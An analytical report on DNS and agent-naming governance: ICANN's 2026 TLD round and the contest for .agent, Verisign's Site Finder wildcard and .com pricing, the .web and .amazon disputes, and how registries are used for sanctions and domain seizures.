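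Under the draft rules for ICANN's 2026 round of new TLDs, a technical team would look for collisions in logs from root servers and resolvers. These logs are good for finding private names that leak out of company networks, because a leaked name reaches the root as a query for a TLD that doesn't exist. They are much worse for finding blockchain names, because the special software that resolves those names never queries the root. The logs are also becoming harder to interpret. The ISPCP (2026), which represents internet providers within ICANN, attributes this to privacy features in DNS and to the alternative systems themselves.

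The SSAC made four recommendations:

- The technical team should carry out the first assessment of each proposed TLD.
- It should be able to advise against a dangerous TLD before ICANN puts it in the root, even for a trial.
- It should be allowed to consider widely used systems outside DNS.
- It should be free to change its methods as new risks appear.

The proposal to consider outside systems creates an awkward incentive, because if prior use could block a TLD, people could claim thousands of them on a blockchain at little cost and then obstruct ICANN's applicants. ICANN would need a test for serious use, as Mueller pointed out in 2001. The SSAC partly deals with this by limiting its advice to "known, widely used" systems, but it sets no numerical threshold. The test matters to applicants because a high-risk finding could add $100,000 to $150,000 to the standard $227,000 fee, Murphy reports.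 He also quotes the general counsel of ENS, who wanted ICANN to treat a TLD that already exists elsewhere as a "compromised asset" but to give its existing operator no preference. That would suit ENS, whose .eth can never enter ICANN's root because ETH is the protected three-letter code for Ethiopia.

ICANN has also begun to work with the outside systems. *ICANN's Technical Study Group on New gTLD Integrations with Alternative Naming Systems* describes a group that is studying how one name could work in both DNS and another system. The group includes members from Unstoppable Domains and ENS. If the same person always held the name in both systems, the two would give compatible answers. For .agent, that would require one operator to control every version, or the operators to honour each other's registrations. Otherwise, software makers will decide which version most agents use. Few people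 change default settings, so a company that supplied the standard lookup code for agents could make one .agent dominant without owning it.

### What has to be unique

An agent index gives each agent an identifier and helps people find an agent that suits them. These disputes tend to conflate the two jobs. The case for a single root concerns identifiers, because if invoices.agent can refer to two agents, a payment can go to the wrong one. Two directories can list different agents, or rank the same agents differently, without causing this problem, as long as each entry contains an identifier that refers to the same agent everywhere.

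The Internet Architecture Board drew this distinction. It expected directories to develop for people who didn't know the exact name they wanted, and thought a directory should return a unique DNS name for the user's software to look up in the normal way. One proposal for agents filed with the IETF, DN-ANR, works similarly. Other services find the right agent, and DN-ANR turns its domain name into an address and checks that the answer is authentic. Even Agent Community, an applicant for .agent, accepts that trust can work without the TLD. Its *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* says the holder of any domain could meet the group's standard for verified agents.

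The latest NANDA draft can let clients choose their own registry because an identifier such as orders@moon-bakery.example contains a domain name that is already unique. Two honest registries that check the domain should agree about who controls the identifier. The draft has no root of its own because it relies on the DNS root.

Identifiers derived from cryptographic keys come closer to working without a root. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, uses them for sites under .onion. Software turns each site's public key into a 56-character address. Two owners have a negligible chance of getting the same address, so nobody has to assign addresses. A site can prove it owns its address by signing with the matching secret key.

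Such identifiers disprove the claim that unique names need a single maintainer. But they fit the board's broader point that everyone must follow the same rules, since all Tor software must calculate addresses the same way. The formula keeps names unique, as the odd-and-even rule does, but the owners don't have to agree on who gets which names.

The drawback is that people can't tell who owns an address by looking at a long string of characters. A thief can generate keys until one gives an address with the same first few characters as the supplier's. If someone steals the supplier's secret key, the supplier has to move to a new address or rely on a registry to announce the replacement key, and whoever runs that registry could announce a false one. The payment agent also has to learn first which key is the supplier's. If the two firms already have a contract, they can write the key into it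 and do without a root. A new customer who has only seen the supplier's name on a bill still needs a trustworthy way to find the matching key.

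## What can a registry do with its control over answers?

A registry operator decides what happens when somebody looks up a name that nobody owns. Until 15 September 2003, Verisign's servers returned an error for such names under .com and .net. That day, Verisign began answering with the address of its own website, Site Finder, which showed a search engine and paid links. The service lasted less than three weeks, and the dispute over it ended in a 2006 settlement whose renewal terms still protect Verisign's control of .com.

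### How the wildcard worked

A DNS wildcard is a record with an asterisk in place of the first part of a name. If a zone contains a record for *.com and no closer match for the name in the query, the server creates an answer from the wildcard's data. The reply looks exactly like a normal one, as the IAB's *Architectural Concerns on the Use of DNS Wildcards* (2003) points out, so the resolver can't tell that the name doesn't exist.

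Verisign added one wildcard to each of the two zones. Working names were unaffected, but anyone who mistyped example.com as exmaple.com now reached Site Finder, as did anyone who looked up a name that was registered but not yet in use.

Verisign designed Site Finder for people using web browsers. But a DNS query doesn't indicate whether it comes from a browser, a mail server or a printer, and a lot of software relied on the "no such domain" error that Site Finder replaced.

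The wildcard disrupted mail. Previously, if someone misspelled the domain in an address, the sender's mail server got an error and could report the mistake at once. With the wildcard, the server accepted the message and tried to deliver it to a Verisign machine set up to refuse mail. The sender heard about the mistake only after that machine refused the message, which could take days if the machine was slow or down. A bug in the machine could also make lost messages look delivered.

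Simple spam filters that rejected mail from nonexistent domains could no longer detect them under .com, because every .com domain now seemed to exist. One large mail operator told the IAB that mail from nonexistent domains still made up about 10% of its incoming mail attempts. Mobile users who paid by data volume received a 17-kilobyte page instead of an error that would have fitted in a single packet.

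The wildcard also gave Verisign other people's data. Stephen Crocker, who chaired ICANN's security committee (SSAC), says in *The Site Finder Report* that Verisign's mail server received the addresses of both sender and recipient, though Verisign strenuously denied keeping them. He adds that a program on the Site Finder page monitored what visitors did there, and that they could not refuse it.

### How Verisign was made to stop

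The first effective response came from the makers of BIND, a widely used DNS server program, who released a patch for resolvers on 17 September. Andrews (2003), in *BIND 9.1.3-P1 is now available*, attributes the release to "high demand from our users". The .com servers normally give out only referrals to other servers, so a patched resolver could ignore any address that came directly from them. A second version could apply the same rule to every TLD, but it needed exceptions. In *bind patches++* (2003), Paul Vixie, who ran the organisation behind BIND, gave the examples of .de, where the German registry kept some customers' addresses in the TLD itself, and .museum, which had its own wildcard.

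A Verisign spokesman said that internet providers were free to bypass Site Finder but questioned whether a patch would break internet standards, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *News of ISC Developing BIND Patch* (Wong, 2003). The IAB worried instead that the same name would give different results on different networks, because some providers patched their resolvers, others considered blocking Verisign's machine, and a few thought about running a similar service for their own profit.

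In a commentary published on 19 September, the IAB found that Verisign had not violated the DNS specifications but called the effect on users "disastrous". It advised against any wildcard without the informed consent of the people whose domains lay beneath it. The same day, ICANN asked Verisign to suspend the service. Verisign's head of naming services refused two days later, writing in *Letter from Russell Lewis to Paul Twomey* (2003) that it would be premature to act before the company had reviewed the data.

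ICANN turned the request into a demand on 3 October. In its *Advisory Concerning Demand to Remove VeriSign's Wildcard*, ICANN accused Verisign of breaking its .com and .net contracts by, among other things, offering an unauthorised service and failing to act as a neutral registry. ICANN gave the company until 6 p.m. California time the next day to remove the wildcard. Larson (2003) told network operators in *Removal of wildcard A records from .com and .net zones* that Verisign had asked for an extension and ICANN had refused. Verisign then scheduled the removal to finish by the deadline.

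Verisign probably backed down because of its contracts with ICANN. It had held out for more than two weeks against the patch, the IAB and at least three lawsuits, but it gave way within a day after ICANN threatened to enforce the agreements under which Verisign ran .com and .net. The engineers' work still mattered, because ICANN based much of its case on the failures they had documented.

### Verisign's defence

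In its July 2004 report, the SSAC conceded that Site Finder had no "network-shattering effects" but objected that Verisign had changed a core service abruptly and left others to deal with the consequences. It recommended that public TLDs phase out wildcards and that registry operators give notice and consult before making such changes. Two weeks later, the ICANN board accepted the report and halted new wildcards until it had confirmed the technical standards (ICANN, *SSAC Report on Redirection in the COM and NET Domains*, 2004).

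Verisign had a better case than its critics acknowledged. In its reply to the committee, Verisign (2004) noted that fourteen other TLDs already had wildcards, and that ICANN's own contract for .museum permitted one. It also published emails from May 2003 in which committee members discussed a wildcard in .biz. Vixie wrote then that he didn't think the committee had "standing" to object, but four months later he helped lead the opposition to Site Finder. An early draft of the committee's first statement contained finished recommendations, while its analysis section contained a request that colleagues "please dump stuff into this section". The committee never measured the damage, although ICANN had asked it for evidence.

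Verisign's evidence that people liked the service was weaker. In its survey, 84% of users who had tried Site Finder preferred it to an error message. That is plausible for people using a browser, but the survey didn't cover the mail administrators who had to rebuild their filters. By Verisign's own figures, only 69% of Site Finder's traffic came from web browsing. Crocker replied that browser plug-ins already offered the same help to people who wanted it, while a change inside .com imposed it on everyone.

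The owner of a registered domain chooses which services to run there, but nobody had made that choice for an unregistered name like exmaple.com. This difference counts against an essay on CircleID, which argued that Site Finder was nothing special because most registered domains also fail to respond to many kinds of connection. The fourteen precedents don't show that Site Finder was ordinary either, since a wildcard in .museum affected far fewer people than one in .com.

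Verisign was right that no technical rule forbade the wildcard. The SSAC left it to ICANN to decide whether Verisign's contracts did, and no court ever ruled on the question.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Verisign sued ICANN in February 2004. It claimed that ICANN had exceeded its role as a coordinator, and that Verisign's rivals had violated antitrust law by using ICANN to block Site Finder and other new services. A federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed the antitrust claim that August, and Verisign took its contract claims to a California court. ICANN's board approved a settlement on 28 February 2006 by nine votes to five. The US Commerce Department, which had its own agreement with Verisign over .com, approved the new .com contract in November.

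Registry operators now describe new services to ICANN for review before launch. ICANN can send a service to a panel of technical experts if it might threaten the stability of DNS. The operator of .travel proposed a wildcard in 2006, and ICANN turned it down after the panel reported a risk. ICANN has since changed its standard contract for generic TLDs to ban wildcards and "any other method" of making up answers, and to require the registry's servers to return the error. SSAC's *Wildcard TLDs* (2026) reproduces the clause.

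The same slides contain a request to exempt TLDs that belong to a single brand. Google could, for example, make any name under .youtube lead somewhere useful. The exemption fits the IAB's original reasoning, because the harm in 2003 fell on other people with names in the zone, and a single-brand TLD has no other name holders.

The 2006 contract gave Verisign near-permanent control of .com. It renews automatically unless an arbitrator or court finds that Verisign has fundamentally breached certain duties and Verisign then fails to comply with the ruling. ICANN can't offer .com to another company just because that company would run it better or more cheaply. The previous contract also favoured Verisign at renewal but gave ICANN more grounds to refuse.

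### The price of a .com name

The settlement also let Verisign raise its wholesale fee, which registrars pay for each year of a .com registration, by 7% in four of the next six years. The Commerce Department froze the fee in 2012. In 2018 it agreed to allow increases of up to 7% in the last four years of every six-year period, and ICANN added this to the contract in 2020.

| Date | Fee per year | Basis |
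|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $6.00 | Fee at the time of the settlement |
| January 2012 | $7.85 | Four rises of 7% under the 2006 contract |
| September 2021 | $8.39 | First rise after the freeze |
| September 2024 | $10.26 | Three more rises |
| November 2026 | $10.97 | First rise of the next four-year window |

Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026) gives the latest figure and notes that the contract sets it as a ceiling. If Verisign takes every increase it is allowed, the fee will reach about $13.40 in 2029. According to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations*, there were 161 million .com names at the end of 2025, so the 71-cent increase in November 2026 is worth about $114 million a year.

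The fee has risen 83% in twenty years, compared with somewhat over 60% for American consumer prices. The increase isn't extortionate, and the contract gives domain owners some real protection. Verisign must offer every registrar the same price, so it can't charge richer owners more. Owners can also renew for up to ten years before a rise takes effect. But the comparison with inflation only shows that the current fee is reasonable if $6.00 was a fair price to begin with.

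In a 2005 tender for .net, Verisign kept the contract by cutting its fee from $6.00 to $3.50, plus 75 cents for ICANN. ICANN has since renewed the contract without another tender, and the contract caps annual fee increases at 10%. OSIR's *Verisign .net Price Increase 2027* (2026) reports that the fee will be $12.00 from March 2027, which is more than three times the $3.50 that competition produced. Verisign (2026) reported operating income of $1.12 billion on revenue of $1.66 billion for 2025, a margin of 67%.

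An established business with a .com address has much less choice than someone choosing a new name. Its customers have the address in their contacts and contracts, and moving to another registrar doesn't help because every registrar pays Verisign for .com names. Verisign can point out that people choosing a new name have hundreds of other TLDs, and that .com holds only about 42% of all registrations.

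Critics have challenged Verisign on antitrust grounds several times. The Coalition for ICANN Transparency sued Verisign over the 2006 terms, and a federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2009. It ended two years later without a ruling that Verisign had broken the law. Michael Palage, a former ICANN director, asked ICANN to undo the 2023 renewal of .net. Domain Incite's *.com is shrinking but Verisign raises prices again anyway* reports his claims that the industry was close to becoming "a cartel" and that Verisign supplied $55 million of ICANN's budget in return for special treatment. ICANN rejected the request. In November 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jerry Nadler urged the Justice Department to investigate Verisign's pricing. At the end of that month, ICANN renewed the .com contract until 2030.

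The alleged bargain for special treatment is hard to prove, but ICANN negotiates the price cap with one of its largest sources of income, and registrants, who ultimately pay, take no part in those talks. So far the Commerce Department has restrained the .com price more than ICANN has, and the department's position has changed with the administration.

### A paid substitute for a missing agent

Suppose the supplier has shut down its old invoicing agent, and the payment agent looks up the old name in an agent index. The index should report that no such agent exists. Instead, its operator returns the record of a payment company that has bought the right to receive failed lookups. This differs from ranking agents in search results because the payment agent asked for one particular agent.

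A person who landed on Site Finder could see that it was a search page, but the payment agent receives a well-formed record with the operator's genuine signature and a description of an agent that accepts invoice payments. It may send the $50,000 unless its software checks that the record matches the name it asked for. Even if the company passes the money on, it learns whom the supplier does business with and for how much.

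Some of the checks used in 2003 would also work on an agent index. Outsiders could look up random names, as engineers could with .com, to see whether the operator answers for unregistered ones. But an operator that tailors its answers to each client could hide this from testers. DNSSEC would help if the index were built on DNS, because the signature on a wildcard answer shows how many parts the original record's name had, which lets a resolver tell that the server expanded a wildcard.

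The BIND patch would be harder to repeat for an agent index. It worked because a genuine reply from the .com servers was a referral, while Verisign's substitute was an address. In something like the NANDA Index, genuine and substitute replies would both be ordinary agent records, so a filter couldn't separate them by type. Clients would have to compare names or demand a signed claim from an issuer they already trust. Someone independent of the index operator would also have to write the filter, as BIND's developers were independent of Verisign. An operator that also supplied the standard client software would have little reason to release a patch that blocked its own substitute replies.

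The IETF or the IAB could condemn the practice but, like the IAB in 2003, would have no power to stop it. Customers could sue, but Site Finder ended before the first lawsuits had made significant progress.

An agent index could have an equivalent of ICANN's demand only if somebody held a contract over the index operator. Under DNS-AID, the standard ban on wildcards would already bind most operators of generic TLDs. It would not bind the supplier, who may put a wildcard in its own domain and is responsible if it misleads anyone. A privately run index would start with no such contract. Its founders would have to require the operator to return a signed "not found" and to put any suggestions in a separate, labelled field, and they would have to give an outside body the power to replace an operator that breaks these rules.

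## Who decides who gets a contested name?

Verisign's hold on .com shows how hard it is to replace a registry operator that already has a contract, so the initial choice of operator matters a lot. For new generic TLDs, ICANN makes that choice in occasional application rounds. It held a large one in 2012 and didn't open the next until April 2026.

### From application to root zone

An applicant names the TLD it wants, pays a fee and answers questions about its finances, technical plans and policies. ICANN and its contractors look for criminal convictions and a record of cybersquatting (registering names to exploit other people's trademarks). They also check that the TLD won't endanger the DNS or look too much like an existing one. Some geographic names need a government's consent.

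Outsiders then have about four months to object. Mondaq's *Joining The Dots* lists four grounds: the TLD is confusingly similar to another, it infringes a trademark or other legal right, it offends accepted norms of morality and public order, or a significant part of its target community opposes it. The World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce run the panels that decide these cases. A successful objection can end an application or, as *The Fight For A String* (2026) explains, force it to compete with a rival application when only one can be approved.

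Governments don't have to base their complaints on these grounds. Any member of ICANN's governmental committee can warn an applicant early. If the committee reaches a consensus, it can advise ICANN's board to reject the application.

Several applicants for the same name may remain after these steps, but ICANN can add only one of them to the root. ICANN's *Contention Set Resolution* describes two main ways of choosing. An applicant that says it represents a particular community can ask for Community Priority Evaluation, in which an outside firm scores the application against published criteria. If it passes, it beats every ordinary applicant, regardless of how much they could bid. If no community applicant passes, or more than one does, the remaining applicants go to an auction run by ICANN. The price rises in rounds until one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which its last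 rival dropped out. The winner must still sign a contract with ICANN and pass technical tests before its TLD enters the root zone.

### The 2012 round

ICANN received 1,930 applications for new top-level domains (TLDs) in 2012, at $185,000 each. By September 2025, it had added 1,241 new TLDs to the root, and applicants had withdrawn 646 applications, according to ICANN's *Current Statistics*. ICANN's own auctions settled only 16 of the 234 contests between applicants.

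Applicants settled many of the others among themselves, often through private auctions in which the winner's payment went to the losers. If four companies wanted a name and one bought it for $9 million, the other three could each receive $3 million for an application that had cost $185,000. Some companies therefore applied for names partly in the hope of being paid to lose. Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, a guide by a group that wants .agent, claims that private auctions settled 218 contests. That figure is too high. It seems to be 234 minus 16, which would include the contests that ended in some other way and the one that remained open.

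In 2012 a community applicant needed 14 out of 16 points to win a community evaluation. The winners included the applicants for .osaka, .radio, .hotel, .eco and .spa. The evaluator, the Economist Intelligence Unit, turned down applicants for .music and .gay that also had broad support.

The .music applicant scored zero out of four for the existence of a community. Its 42 supporting organisations were genuine, but the evaluators found they had never acted together as a music community. The .gay applicant scored zero out of four for the match between the name and its community. The evaluators thought the word covered far more people than the 7 million registered with the applicant's partners, and didn't describe some of the people the applicant included, such as transgender people and heterosexual allies. Yet the winning .spa community included makers and distributors of spa products, whom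 the word "spa" doesn't describe either.

An arbitration panel upheld the .hotel result in 2016 but noted that neither the evaluator nor ICANN had any process for comparing one evaluation with another. Another panel ruled that year that ICANN's board had not properly checked how the evaluators reached their decisions on .inc, .llc and .llp. ICANN then hired the consultancy FTI, which concluded in 2017 that the evaluators had applied the criteria consistently, although they had not always cited their research. FTI did not rescore the applications, so its review is weak evidence that the results were right. DotMusic obtained .music through a settlement with its rivals, while .gay went to an ordinary applicant. Community priority was meant to protect groups that couldn't afford an auction, but a strict reading of the criteria favoured trades with established associations over larger and looser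 groups.

**The .web auction.** Many people in the domain name business saw .web as the new TLD most likely to compete with .com. Seven applicants wanted it. A private auction required all of them to agree, and a small company called Nu Dot Co refused. A rival applicant, Ruby Glen, suspected that someone else was behind Nu Dot Co and sued to postpone ICANN's auction, but a judge declined to stop it. In July 2016 Nu Dot Co won with a bid of $135 million, more than three times the previous record of $41.5 million for .shop.

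Days later, Verisign disclosed that it had supplied the money. Under a 2015 contract, if Nu Dot Co won, it would ask ICANN to transfer .web to Verisign. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this broke a rule against selling or transferring an application, and that the other bidders had not known whom they were bidding against. Verisign replied that Nu Dot Co had kept its application and had only promised a later transfer, which would need ICANN's consent. Other applicants had made similar deals during the round.

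The US Justice Department investigated for about a year and closed the case in January 2018 without taking action. Afilias then turned to ICANN's Independent Review Process. In May 2021 the panel ruled that ICANN should have decided whether the deal broke its rules, and told the board to do so. The panel itself refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co. The board found no violation in 2023, and Afilias's successor company began another review. Agent Community's guide, published in 2026, reports that .web is still not in the root.

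Even with disclosure, an auction gives the name to whoever will pay most, and a company protecting a dominant product can have more at stake than a newcomer hoping to compete with it. This doesn't prove that Verisign wanted to hold .web back, since it could also profit by selling .web names, but ICANN couldn't tell from the auction which motive Verisign had.

ICANN also had an interest in the outcome, because it kept the auction proceeds. Its auction fund held $217 million in June 2023. Domain Incite reports that ICANN has used the proceeds and their investment income to rebuild its reserves and pay for grants.

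### Amazon and the Amazon

Amazon, the retailer, applied in 2012 for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Nobody else applied, so there was no auction. That November, Brazil and Peru warned the company that they objected. Both belong to the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, along with Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Suriname and Venezuela.

The states' best argument was that a TLD, unlike a trademark, can have only one holder. A river and a bookseller can share a name, and so can two companies that sell different goods, but only one party can run .amazon. ICANN would be giving a company lasting control of the name of a region where tens of millions of people live, and nobody had asked those people. The governments saw themselves as the only parties in the process who could speak for them.

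Amazon's best argument was that it had followed the rules. Before the application round opened, ICANN and the governments had negotiated lists of geographic names that would need official consent, and "Amazon" was not on them. If governments could protect a name after seeing who had applied for it, applicants could not rely on the lists. The company also owned trademarks for the word in many countries, including Brazil and Peru. People in most of the region say Amazonas or Amazônia, and the company had applied for neither.

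In July 2013 the governmental committee advised ICANN to reject all three applications, without giving reasons. It could issue this advice only because the United States, which had opposed it, chose not to block it. An official whom ICANN had appointed to object in the public interest also brought a case on behalf of the region's communities, but an arbitrator dismissed it in January 2014. ICANN's board followed the governments' advice anyway and rejected the applications that May.

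Amazon took the rejection to independent review and won in July 2017. A majority of the panel held that the board had relied on the governments' advice without judging for itself whether good public policy reasons supported it. The panel also criticised the governmental committee for not letting the company put its case in writing. It recommended that the board promptly reconsider the applications and give reasons if it rejected them again.

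After the panel's decision, the board could have refused the company .amazon a second time if it had found a good reason for governments to object and explained it. The panel did not award the name to the company, and it did not decide who had the better claim to the word or whether governments could ever have such a reason.

ICANN instead encouraged Amazon and the treaty states to negotiate. At one point the company offered Kindle e-readers and web hosting worth $5 million. The states said they wanted a share in governing the TLD, which Amazon refused. The two sides had not agreed by a final deadline in April 2019, and in May ICANN's board accepted Amazon's own plan. The company agreed to block up to 1,500 names of cultural importance to the region, and to let each state and the treaty organisation use one name for non-commercial purposes. ICANN added .amazon to the root in 2020.

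The governments won concessions and delayed the TLD for years, but they could not stop it once ICANN had to justify a refusal. Amazon had the stronger case under the published rules, though the governments had a fair complaint that those rules protected names on official lists better than names people actually use for a place. An agent index that gave out its own short names would face similar disputes. ANS and DNS-AID avoid most of them by building agents' names on domains that somebody already holds.

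### What ICANN changed for 2026

| | 2012 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per application | $185,000 | $227,000 |
| Applications | 1,930 | 1,615 published, 1,610 confirmed |
| Contests between applicants | 234 | 262, reduced to 226 |
| Community applications | 84 | 16 |
| Score needed for community priority | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Private settlements | Allowed | Banned |

ICANN published the 1,615 applications on 7 October 2026, which it called Reveal Day. Applicants could name substitute TLDs in advance and had two weeks to switch to one. According to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*, 152 of the 287 eligible applications switched, which accounts for the fall in contests. The confirmed list came out on 17 November, and the objection period runs until 16 March 2027.

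ICANN's board announced a ban on private settlements in 2024, after the committee that represents internet users had suggested sealed bids and governments had asked the board to consider drawing lots (ICANN, 2024). From Reveal Day until a contest is over, rivals may not form a joint venture, pay each other to withdraw or discuss a settlement. The ban should discourage people from applying just to be paid for losing. It also sends more contests to auctions whose proceeds go to ICANN.

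Agent Community argues in its guide that the new rules favour communities over rich speculators. The lower pass mark supports that, as does the fact that a community can no longer lose out to a private deal. But Agent Community hopes to benefit from the rules, and there are far fewer community applications than in 2012. The fee may partly explain this. ICANN offered discounts of 75% to 85% to applicants with limited means, yet CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) counts only 50 applications from that programme. North America accounts for 864 of the confirmed applications, and Africa and Latin America together for 27.

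Evaluators in 2012 rejected loose communities too readily. The new scoring may also have replaced that fault with another, because it makes it easier for an applicant to pass by choosing a narrow community. Kathy Kleiman, a co-founder of ICANN's group for non-commercial users, objected in 2025 that evaluators are now allowed to do research only to check what they have been told. They also measure majority support within the community as the applicant defines it. She warned that a well-organised club of Jeep Cherokee drivers could outscore the Cherokee Nation if the Nation didn't file formal opposition.

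### Thirteen applications for .agent

The most contested name on Reveal Day was .agent, with 13 applications. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* names most of the applicants:

- Google, Meta and OpenAI;
- a company that gives Alibaba Cloud's website as its own;
- Radix, XYZ, Intercap and a subsidiary of Identity Digital, which all run or invest in portfolios of TLDs;
- Open Agent Registry, which applied on behalf of a community.

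The Week took its lower figure of ten from The Verge. ICANN's Reveal Day file lists 13, but it predates the two weeks in which applicants could switch to a substitute name. CaptainDNS also counts 13 but warns that its count has not been checked against the November list, so there may now be fewer contenders.

Open Agent Registry, Inc., the company that operates Agent Community, filed the .agent application on 12 August 2026. Nemethi, a contributor to Agent Community, explains in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (2026) that the Agent Community Foundation, an independent non-profit which did not apply itself, would direct policy for the TLD. Because the company applied as a community, it can ask for priority once ICANN has finished evaluating the names and dealing with objections. It will then have 30 days to decide whether to ask and to pay a further $50,000 to $80,000.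 Nemethi expects the community evaluation in 2027.

If it does ask, it can eliminate Google, Meta and OpenAI from the contest by scoring 12 points, but that will be difficult. A name earns four points for matching the community if it is the community's own name, but only two if the public might well think of something else, and "agent" also refers to real estate agents, talent agents and spies. Majority support from the community earns four points, or two if there is significant opposition. With two points on each of these tests, the application would need full points on everything else.

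Agent Community isn't certain to get full marks either, because the evaluators look for organised activity over the previous two years and it began on 3 January 2025, nineteen months before the application. It has better evidence of support. Nemethi reports nearly 30,000 members and letters from organisations such as Hugging Face, Brave and Replit. The evaluators will have to decide whether joining a free group is enough to make these members a community of people who build and run AI agents.

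If the application fails, the name will probably go to auction. Google paid $25 million in 2015 for .app, which also had 13 applicants. However, CircleID's *What ICANN's Contention Sets Reveal About New gTLD Values* cautions that the number of bidders is a poor guide to the price. ICANN gives bidders from its support programme a credit towards a winning bid, but caps it at $1.75 million, which would be little help against Google.

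The winner would have a registry operator's powers over every name under .agent, including names its rivals' agents might need. The rule that stops applicants from paying each other to withdraw also rules out one solution, which is for several applicants to run .agent together through a neutral body, much as the NANDA survey proposes for an agent index. Domain Incite reports that ICANN considered allowing joint ventures but thought them impractical and easy to abuse. Google, Meta and OpenAI could have formed a consortium before they applied, but now they may not discuss one until the contest is over.

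## Can names be used to enforce sanctions and court orders?

A court with jurisdiction over the company that wins .agent will be able to order it to redirect or delete any name under .agent. American courts and police have used registry operators this way since 2010. Doing so saves them from having to find a website's server or its owner, because changing one record stops the name from working. The site stays online, so its owner can often bring it back under another name.

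| Layer | Intervention | What it stops | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root zone | Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's TLDs | About 5 million names | ICANN refused |
| Root zone | Creditors tried to seize the TLDs of Iran, North Korea and Syria | Every name under them | Two courts refused |
| Registry operator or registrar (accounts differ) | US agents seized mooo.com | About 84,000 sites | They reversed it within two days |
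| Registry operator | US agents seized bodog.com | One name, worldwide | The warrant bypassed the Canadian registrar |
| Registrar | ICANN's contracts require action against phishing and similar abuse | Usually one name | In force since April 2024 |
| CA | CAs revoked certificates of sanctioned Russian bodies | Trusted connections, but not the name | Russia set up its own CA |

### Two attempts to change the root

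Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN asking it to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, help get certificates for names under them revoked, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made atrocities possible, and that without those sites people would look for reliable information under other TLDs.

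On 2 March, Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian domains. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Neylon, 2022) quotes his reasons. He said that ICANN's role with country-code TLDs is mainly to check requests from the country concerned, and that the agreed policies don't let it disconnect one country at another's request. He said doing so would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. He added that ICANN had no power over certificates and that independent operators maintained the root servers.

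He was right about certificates, but his answer about root servers was incomplete. The address in Fedorov's letter belongs to the one root server that ICANN runs, so ICANN could have switched off its machines in Russia. Russian resolvers would then have queried other root servers.

In a covering note passed on with *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (Peregrine, 2022), ICANN's David Olive wrote that no single actor can control the internet or shut it down. That is true of the whole network, but Verisign and ICANN's affiliate PTI could together have removed .ru from the root zone. ICANN's own policy kept it from pursuing this.

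Silicon UK reported that five million names were at stake. Many of their owners had nothing to do with the war, and some opposed it. Russia's national DNS could also have kept .ru working at home, so Russians would still have seen the propaganda the measure was meant to block, while foreigners lost access to every Russian site.

*UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access* (Teelucksingh, 2022) quotes a message from Kyiv in which Oksana Prykhodko complained that ICANN had given Ukraine's digital infrastructure no real support. This is a fair criticism of neutrality, which harms the victim of an attack more than the attacker. But Ukraine was not alone in seeking action against Russia. *Rebuilding Trust* (Internet Society, 2022) reports that several governments, companies and institutions were proposing ways to disconnect the country. The society's president,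 Andrew Sullivan, called this a "slippery slope" towards a fragmented internet, according to Tech Newsday's *ICANN Reject Ukraine's Plea To Revoke Russia's Top Level Domains* (2022). ICANN had no rule for deciding which later wars and governments would qualify, and it would have needed one if it had agreed to Ukraine's request.

In *Weinstein v. Iran*, American courts had already considered a request to take over country-code TLDs. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won judgments totaling about $1.8 billion against Iran, North Korea and Syria, but could not collect the money. In June 2014 they served ICANN with writs to seize .ir, .kp and .sy, planning to sell or license the right to run them.

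A district judge threw out the writs that November. Domain Incite's *Judge blocks seizure of Iran’s ccTLD* quotes his reasoning that a country-code TLD doesn't exist apart from the services of the people who run it, so it wasn't property that creditors could seize under local law.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result in August 2016 on other grounds. Henderson (2016), in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, wrote the opinion. She assumed, without deciding, that the TLDs were property. There was some evidence for this, since the island state of Tuvalu had sold or leased the right to manage .tv for millions of dollars. But the statute lets a court protect people who don't owe the debt, and she found that a forced transfer of .ir would harm ICANN and others:

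1. ICANN would have to accept a new operator without following its normal process, which checks for technical competence and a commitment to local users.
2. The list of names under .ir is on servers abroad, not in the root zone, and ICANN expected their operator to keep it. The new operator would then be unable to direct people to existing .ir sites.
3. Iran could order its internet providers to go on using the old servers, and countries that trade with Iran might do the same. One .ir name could then lead to different sites in different places.
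4. Governments and network operators might lose faith in ICANN and move to another root.

Henderson cited Mueller on the strength of the established root, but thought a court-ordered transfer might still split it. Harm to existing .ir names was close to certain, but a general revolt against ICANN was a guess, which she called only "not beyond imagining".

The root is still subject to American law after the decision. Henderson used the discretion that this particular statute gave her, and the creditors had lost some of their other arguments by failing to raise them properly. Congress could pass a law that gives judges less discretion, and ICANN, as a California corporation, would have to obey it.

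### Seizures through the registry

In 2010 the US immigration and customs agency, ICE, began seizing domain names under Operation In Our Sites. Its agents took their evidence to a judge, who signed a warrant without hearing from the owner. The registry operator then pointed the name to a government server that displayed a warning banner. Kravitz reported for Wired that the government had seized about 750 names this way by early 2012.

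The largest known error came on the evening of Friday 11 February 2011, when ICE seized mooo.com and other names while pursuing sites with child abuse images. Mooo.com belonged to FreeDNS, a service that let users create their own names under shared domains. About 84,000 sites, most of them personal pages and small businesses, began showing a banner about the penalties for child pornography. The authorities reversed the seizure that Sunday, but TorrentFreak reports that the banners took another three days to disappear because resolvers had stored the false address.

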